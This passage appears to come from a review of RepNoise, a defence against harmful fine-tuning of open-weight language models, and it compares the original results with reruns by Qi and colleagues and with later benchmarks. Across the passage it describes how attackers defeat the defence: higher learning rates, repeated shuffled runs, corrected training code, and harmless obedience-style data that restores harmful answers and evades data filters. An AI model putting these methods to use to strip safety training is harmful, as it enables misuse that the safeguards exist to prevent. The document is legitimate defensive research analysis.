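| Alpaca | 1.02 → 1.68 | 1.16 → 2.13 |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that RepNoise defends against both identity shifting and fine-tuning on Alpaca, but their results do not support this. Under identity shifting, the defended model's harmfulness rating rose about three-quarters as much as the undefended model's. Under Alpaca, it rose nearly 50% more than the undefended model's. The identity-shifting test used β = 4, the setting with the clearest drop in probe accuracy and therefore the best evidence of removal, yet ten harmless examples brought back much of the harmful behaviour.

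The defence held up better in a third experiment. Rosati and colleagues trained the RepNoise model on the five structured-record datasets from the trainability tests, then ran their lightest harmful attack. Before the attack, harmfulness scores were 0.16 or below. After it, four of the five models scored between 0.00 and 0.08, no worse than without the extra training. The fifth, trained on CACAPO, a collection of Dutch and English news, reached 0.27, and Rosati and colleagues warn that further harmless training might undo the defence. The low scores before the attack are not strong evidence of removal, because the undefended model stayed at 0.06 or below after the same training, which does not seem to make either model less safe.

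In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues used this kind of experiment to test the removal claim. They argue that if a model has lost an ability, training it on unrelated data should not restore it. They trained the β = 0.001 model released by Rosati's team on one of two sets of 100 harmless examples, repeating each experiment five times. One set again taught the model to be an obedient assistant, and the other came from Alpaca. When they then tested the model on harmful questions from three benchmarks, it had largely recovered its ability to answer them.

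This is the most direct evidence against removal, and it concerns the headline model. Qi and colleagues describe the harmless examples as unrelated to harmful questions, which is true of their content, but both sets were well suited to weakening refusals. The obedience set trains the model to begin its answers by agreeing, and the Alpaca examples were selected by a method that compares representations to find harmless data that break safety training. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how often ordinary fine-tuning would undo RepNoise by accident. It still counts against removal, because the examples contained no harmful answers for the model to learn from.

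The test cannot rule out that the model rebuilt the answers from general knowledge, which RepNoise was never meant to erase. Someone who knows how crowds behave and where people carry wallets, for example, can work out how to pick a pocket without instructions. However, Qi and colleagues found the same pattern with TAR on a benchmark of specialised biology, which is harder to reconstruct. The model largely regained its accuracy after training on text that TAR was designed to let it keep.

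Whichever explanation is right for RepNoise, an attacker does not need the harmful dataset that the threat model assumes. This also leaves companies that sell fine-tuning as a service less protected, because a filter for harmful training examples would find none.

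## How well the defence holds under fine-tuning

In their main test of RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues ran six attacks on each model, training it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful BeaverTails examples at one of three learning rates. They then scored the harmfulness of the model's answers to 300 harmful questions. The table gives the scores before the attacks and after three of them.

| Defence | Before | 1,000 examples at 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 examples at 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples at 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
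|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Extra refusal training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Adversarial loss | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Security Vectors | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Adversarial loss, the simpler objective without a noise loss, gave no protection against the heaviest attack. Extra refusal training made the model more vulnerable to the lightest one. Security Vectors did better. During training, it switches on extra weights that have already learned the harmful text, so the rest of the model has little left to learn. This requires the defender to control the attacker's training run, which a developer cannot do once someone has downloaded the weights.

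The harmfulness score of the model defended with RepNoise stayed between 0.08 and 0.13 in all six attacks. After the heaviest attack, a GPT-4 judge rated its answers 1.81 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, compared with 4.27 for the undefended model. Every attack still succeeded by the strict threshold in the team's earlier paper, because each raised the score above its pre-attack value of 0.05. The defence clearly succeeded by the looser standard of doing less harm than an undefended model.

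The test was a best case for the defender, because the team trained the defence on the same examples that the attacks used. High scores are also less reliable, because a model can reach them by imitating the wording of the dataset. A network that started with random weights, and so had no prior knowledge, scored 0.82 this way after the heaviest attack.

### Other tasks and models

For the second task, toxic writing, Rosati and colleagues trained models on 351 toxic continuations of short prompts and measured the toxicity of their output with Perspective API. At the highest learning rate, toxicity rose from 0.24 to 0.71 in the undefended model and from 0.00 to 0.78 in the model with adversarial loss, but fell from 0.17 to 0.07 in the RepNoise model. A drop is odd after training on toxic text, and may mean that the model's writing had deteriorated.

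Deterioration certainly explains some of the results on other models. Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Llama-2-13b-chat and to four chat models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from Qwen 1.5, a Chinese open-weight series. No defended model scored above 0.12 after any attack, while the undefended ones scored between 0.50 and 0.79. But the researchers warn that the very low scores often come from models whose output had collapsed. One Qwen model at first refused to help steal corn from the roadside. Halfway through the attack, it answered that corn "is considered stolen by people who are eating corn". But in the example from the Llama model, the answers stayed fluent and kept advising against theft.

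Collapse offers some protection because a collapsed model is useless to an attacker. It protects less well than continued refusal, because the attacker still has the original download and can try again with gentler settings. The defended version of the main model, Llama-2-7b-chat, also lost its fluency at learning rates of 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁵, which lie between those in the main test. The undefended model remained fluent at these rates and scored 0.72 and 0.77.

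RepNoise also seems to need a model that already refuses harmful requests. On plain Llama-2-7b, which has had no refusal training, it lowered the harmfulness score from 0.58 to 0.08, but fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at the middle learning rate raised it to 0.69.

### Harmful data the defender did not have

Within BeaverTails, the defence also worked against examples that were not in its training data. Rosati and colleagues left five categories of harm out of the defence data, including privacy violations and violence, and then attacked with 1,000 examples from each. The defended model scored between 0.00 and 0.14, and the undefended one between 0.40 and 0.81. Results were similar when the team trained the defence on 5,000 random examples and attacked with 5,000 others.

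RepNoise failed when the attack used harmful questions from a slightly different dataset. HEx-PHI has 330 harmful questions similar in kind to those in BeaverTails, but with different formatting and some new categories, such as malware. An attack with 100 HEx-PHI questions raised the defended model's score to 0.74, whereas the same attack with 100 BeaverTails questions left it at 0.06. The harmful answers in the HEx-PHI attack came from a Llama model that the team had already broken with BeaverTails, so the style of the answers probably changed little, and the difference must lie mostly in the questions.

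Training the defence further on the other 230 HEx-PHI questions lowered the score after the attack to 0.01. This repair works only if the defender has a sample of the kind of data the attacker uses.

Larger changes had mixed effects. The table gives the scores when defence and attack came from different tasks.

| Defence data | Attack data | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Toxic writing | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
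| BeaverTails | Toxic writing | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| None | BeaverTails | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Toxic writing | BeaverTails | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

A defence trained on toxic writing gave some protection against harmful questions and answers. A defence trained on harmful questions and answers made the lightest toxic-writing attack more effective than it was on the undefended model. Rosati and colleagues write in an appendix that this is neither surprising nor a major limitation, since most current neural networks do worse outside their training domain. In their limitations section, however, they write that defenders are unlikely to have data that overlaps much with the attacker's, which fits the threat model better. RepNoise therefore met the generalization condition within one dataset but not across datasets.

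### Heavier attacks and fragile settings

More intensive training on BeaverTails itself also defeated the published model. With 10,000 examples, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ raised the score to 0.74. Two passes through 10,000 examples at the highest rate in the main test also broke the defence, though the team gives no score for that attack. An undefended model reaches 0.73 after 1,000 examples, so on these figures RepNoise made the attacker do roughly ten times as much training. RepNoise does provide weak resistance, but the undefended model needed very little training to break, and even a pass through 10,000 examples takes less than half an hour.

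RepNoise is aimed only at fine-tuning, and it made no statistically significant difference to attacks that get round refusals without any training.

The defence is also hard to reproduce because small changes to its own settings can undo it. The table shows how the model performed after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, with one of the defence's settings changed at a time.

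| Change to the defence | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| None (published settings) | 0.12 |
| Learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74 |
| Two passes through the defence data instead of one | 0.78 |
| β = 0.01 instead of 0.001 | 0.38 |
| β = 0.0001 instead of 0.001 | 0.75 |
| 2,500 training pairs instead of 10,000 | 0.68 |
| Random seed 7 instead of 42 | 0.75 |
| Random seed 17 instead of 42 | 0.77 |

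More defence training made the model easier to attack. Rosati and colleagues think the noise term causes much of this instability, since it acts on thousands of numbers for every token in every layer. They suggest compressing the representations first and adding noise only to what remains.

A random seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as which noise samples it draws. The paper's results for seed 17 are inconsistent. The table of seeds lists scores for the seed 17 model of 0.79 after 1,000 examples at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.77 after 10,000, but according to Appendix E.1, the defence held with this seed for up to three passes at the same learning rate. In both passages, seed 7 failed against 10,000 examples, so at least one of the three seeds gave a model that the main test would have broken.

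The team says it picked seed 42 arbitrarily and did not optimise it, but it used that seed while searching for good settings, so the settings may suit that seed in particular. A developer could work around this by training many candidates and releasing the one that best survives testing. However, this would only show that the released model resists the attacks in the test, and the outcome of an attack also depends partly on chance.

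### The reruns

Qi and colleagues examined that element of chance in the RepNoise model that Rosati's team had released, using the team's code, data, settings and scoring. The original code presented the attack examples in a fixed order and always chose the most probable next token when generating answers, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

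Runs with shuffling off reproduced the published scores, which also fell within the range of the shuffled runs. The original numbers were therefore accurate, but each came from a single run, and results vary widely between runs. An attacker can make several attempts and keep the best. Five attacks with 10,000 examples take 2 hours and 10 minutes, slightly longer than it takes to train the defence.

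Qi and colleagues then repeated the attacks with a widely used training program from Hugging Face. These attacks broke the defence more consistently, leaving the RepNoise model about as vulnerable as the original Llama-2-7b-chat. They also sampled among likely tokens instead of always choosing the most probable one, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, because Rosati and colleagues had found that sampling barely changed their scores.

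A fault in the original attack code is a more likely explanation. Texts in a training batch must have the same length, so the program adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. The original code computed the loss on the padding and the question as well as the answer, so part of each training step went into learning to predict padding. Qi and colleagues computed the loss only on the answer. The undefended model still became harmful under the same weakened attack, so the fault did not create the gap between the two models. However, it made the test easier to withstand than a competent attack would be.

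Qi and colleagues found that 75.3% of the test questions, which Rosati and colleagues describe as unseen, also appeared in the data used for the defence and the attack. Because both had trained on the test questions, it is hard to tell which one the overlap favoured. BeaverTails also contains the same question several times with different answers and conflicting safety labels. The original code used each label as given, which may have let some unsuitable examples through.

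To remove the overlap, Qi and colleagues built a new attack set of 4,986 BeaverTails examples and a new test set of 699 questions, with no overlap between the two sets or with the defence data. They found no significant difference between Llama-2-7b-chat with and without RepNoise. They also used their own training code and kept the most harmful answer to each repeated question, so removing the overlap was not the only change. This is still the most damaging result for RepNoise as a defence, because it concerns new examples from the same dataset on which the method had seemed to generalize. It also casts doubt on the results for held-out categories, which the original team had tested with the faulty code.

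Qi and colleagues mostly used attacks within the range that the original RepNoise paper claimed to cover. As they acknowledge, that paper had already disclosed that high learning rates could defeat the method. They accept that such defences may make harmful fine-tuning harder for some attackers, but they object to broad claims of durability. They compare the problem with the rating of burglary-resistant safes, where a TL-15 safe is rated only to withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim for a language model would specify which kinds of training its defence withstands, and for how long, in the worst of repeated attempts.

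TAR, another defence, has the same problem. Qi and colleagues reran three attacks on it that had reportedly failed or only partly succeeded. For each attack, the best of five runs raised the model's biosecurity accuracy from about 25% to above 60%.

### Later comparisons

By 2026, researchers were using RepNoise as a baseline when testing new defences on newer models. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared RepNoise with Booster and Antibody, two other methods that developers apply before release. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples from each of three sources, changing only the last five layers. The table shows how often the resulting models complied with harmful requests.

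| Model and data | No defence | RepNoise | Booster | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, JailbreakBench | 55% | 53% | 16% | 4% |
| Qwen3-14B, HarmBench | 29% | Collapsed | 9% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B, BeaverTails | 21.5% | 38% | 30% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 74% | 8% | 62% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 37% | Collapsed | 10% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTails | 78% | Collapsed | 43.5% | 7% |

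RepNoise worked well in one of the six cases, made almost no difference in another, and did worse than no defence in a third. In the other three, the output had degraded too far for Huang and colleagues to report a meaningful score. Some of this may reflect poor tuning, since RepNoise needs a new search for settings on every model, which is a practical drawback. The results on Qwen3-14B are still surprising, because the attack was small and did not change the early layers, where much of the defence was found in the original experiments.

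Huang and colleagues' own method kept compliance at its original level in all six cases, but under a threat model that is easier to defend against. Unlike RepNoise, it relies on an added component that blocks harmful training signals, and it assumes the attacker cannot easily remove or bypass that component. The defender's reference data also covered the attacker's examples.

Evidence about immunization methods in general supports the same conclusion, although it comes mostly from image models. Li and colleagues tested IMMA, MIMA, CLAMP and CondNum, but not RepNoise. They measured protection as the percentage by which immunization lowers a model's performance on the unwanted task after fine-tuning. Zero means no protection, and a negative value means that the immunized model learned the task better than the original model did.

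IMMA is meant to stop image generators from learning a particular artist's style. For the painter Thomas Kinkade, its protection fell from 18.4% to 0.8% when the attacker's learning rate was ten times the one used in the original evaluation. The same change reduced the average protection of MIMA, which covers several artists at once, from 20.8% to −5.3%. Different training images, reworded captions and altered starting weights also weakened the defences. CLAMP was also tested on three language models and lost protection there too.

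New harmful data and a higher learning rate each defeated RepNoise in the paper's own tests. These are two of the changes that weakened the many immunization methods that train against a simulated attacker. Those methods naturally overfit to that attacker, but RepNoise doesn't simulate one, so it can't fail in quite the same way.

Preparing for the change did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues immunized a model with five caption wordings instead of one, and an unfamiliar wording still cut IMMA's protection for Van Gogh's style from 20.0% to 6.5%. Immunizing with the attacker's learning rate did not restore the protection either. Rosati and colleagues had more success when they added HEx-PHI questions to their defence data, but they attacked with questions from the same set.
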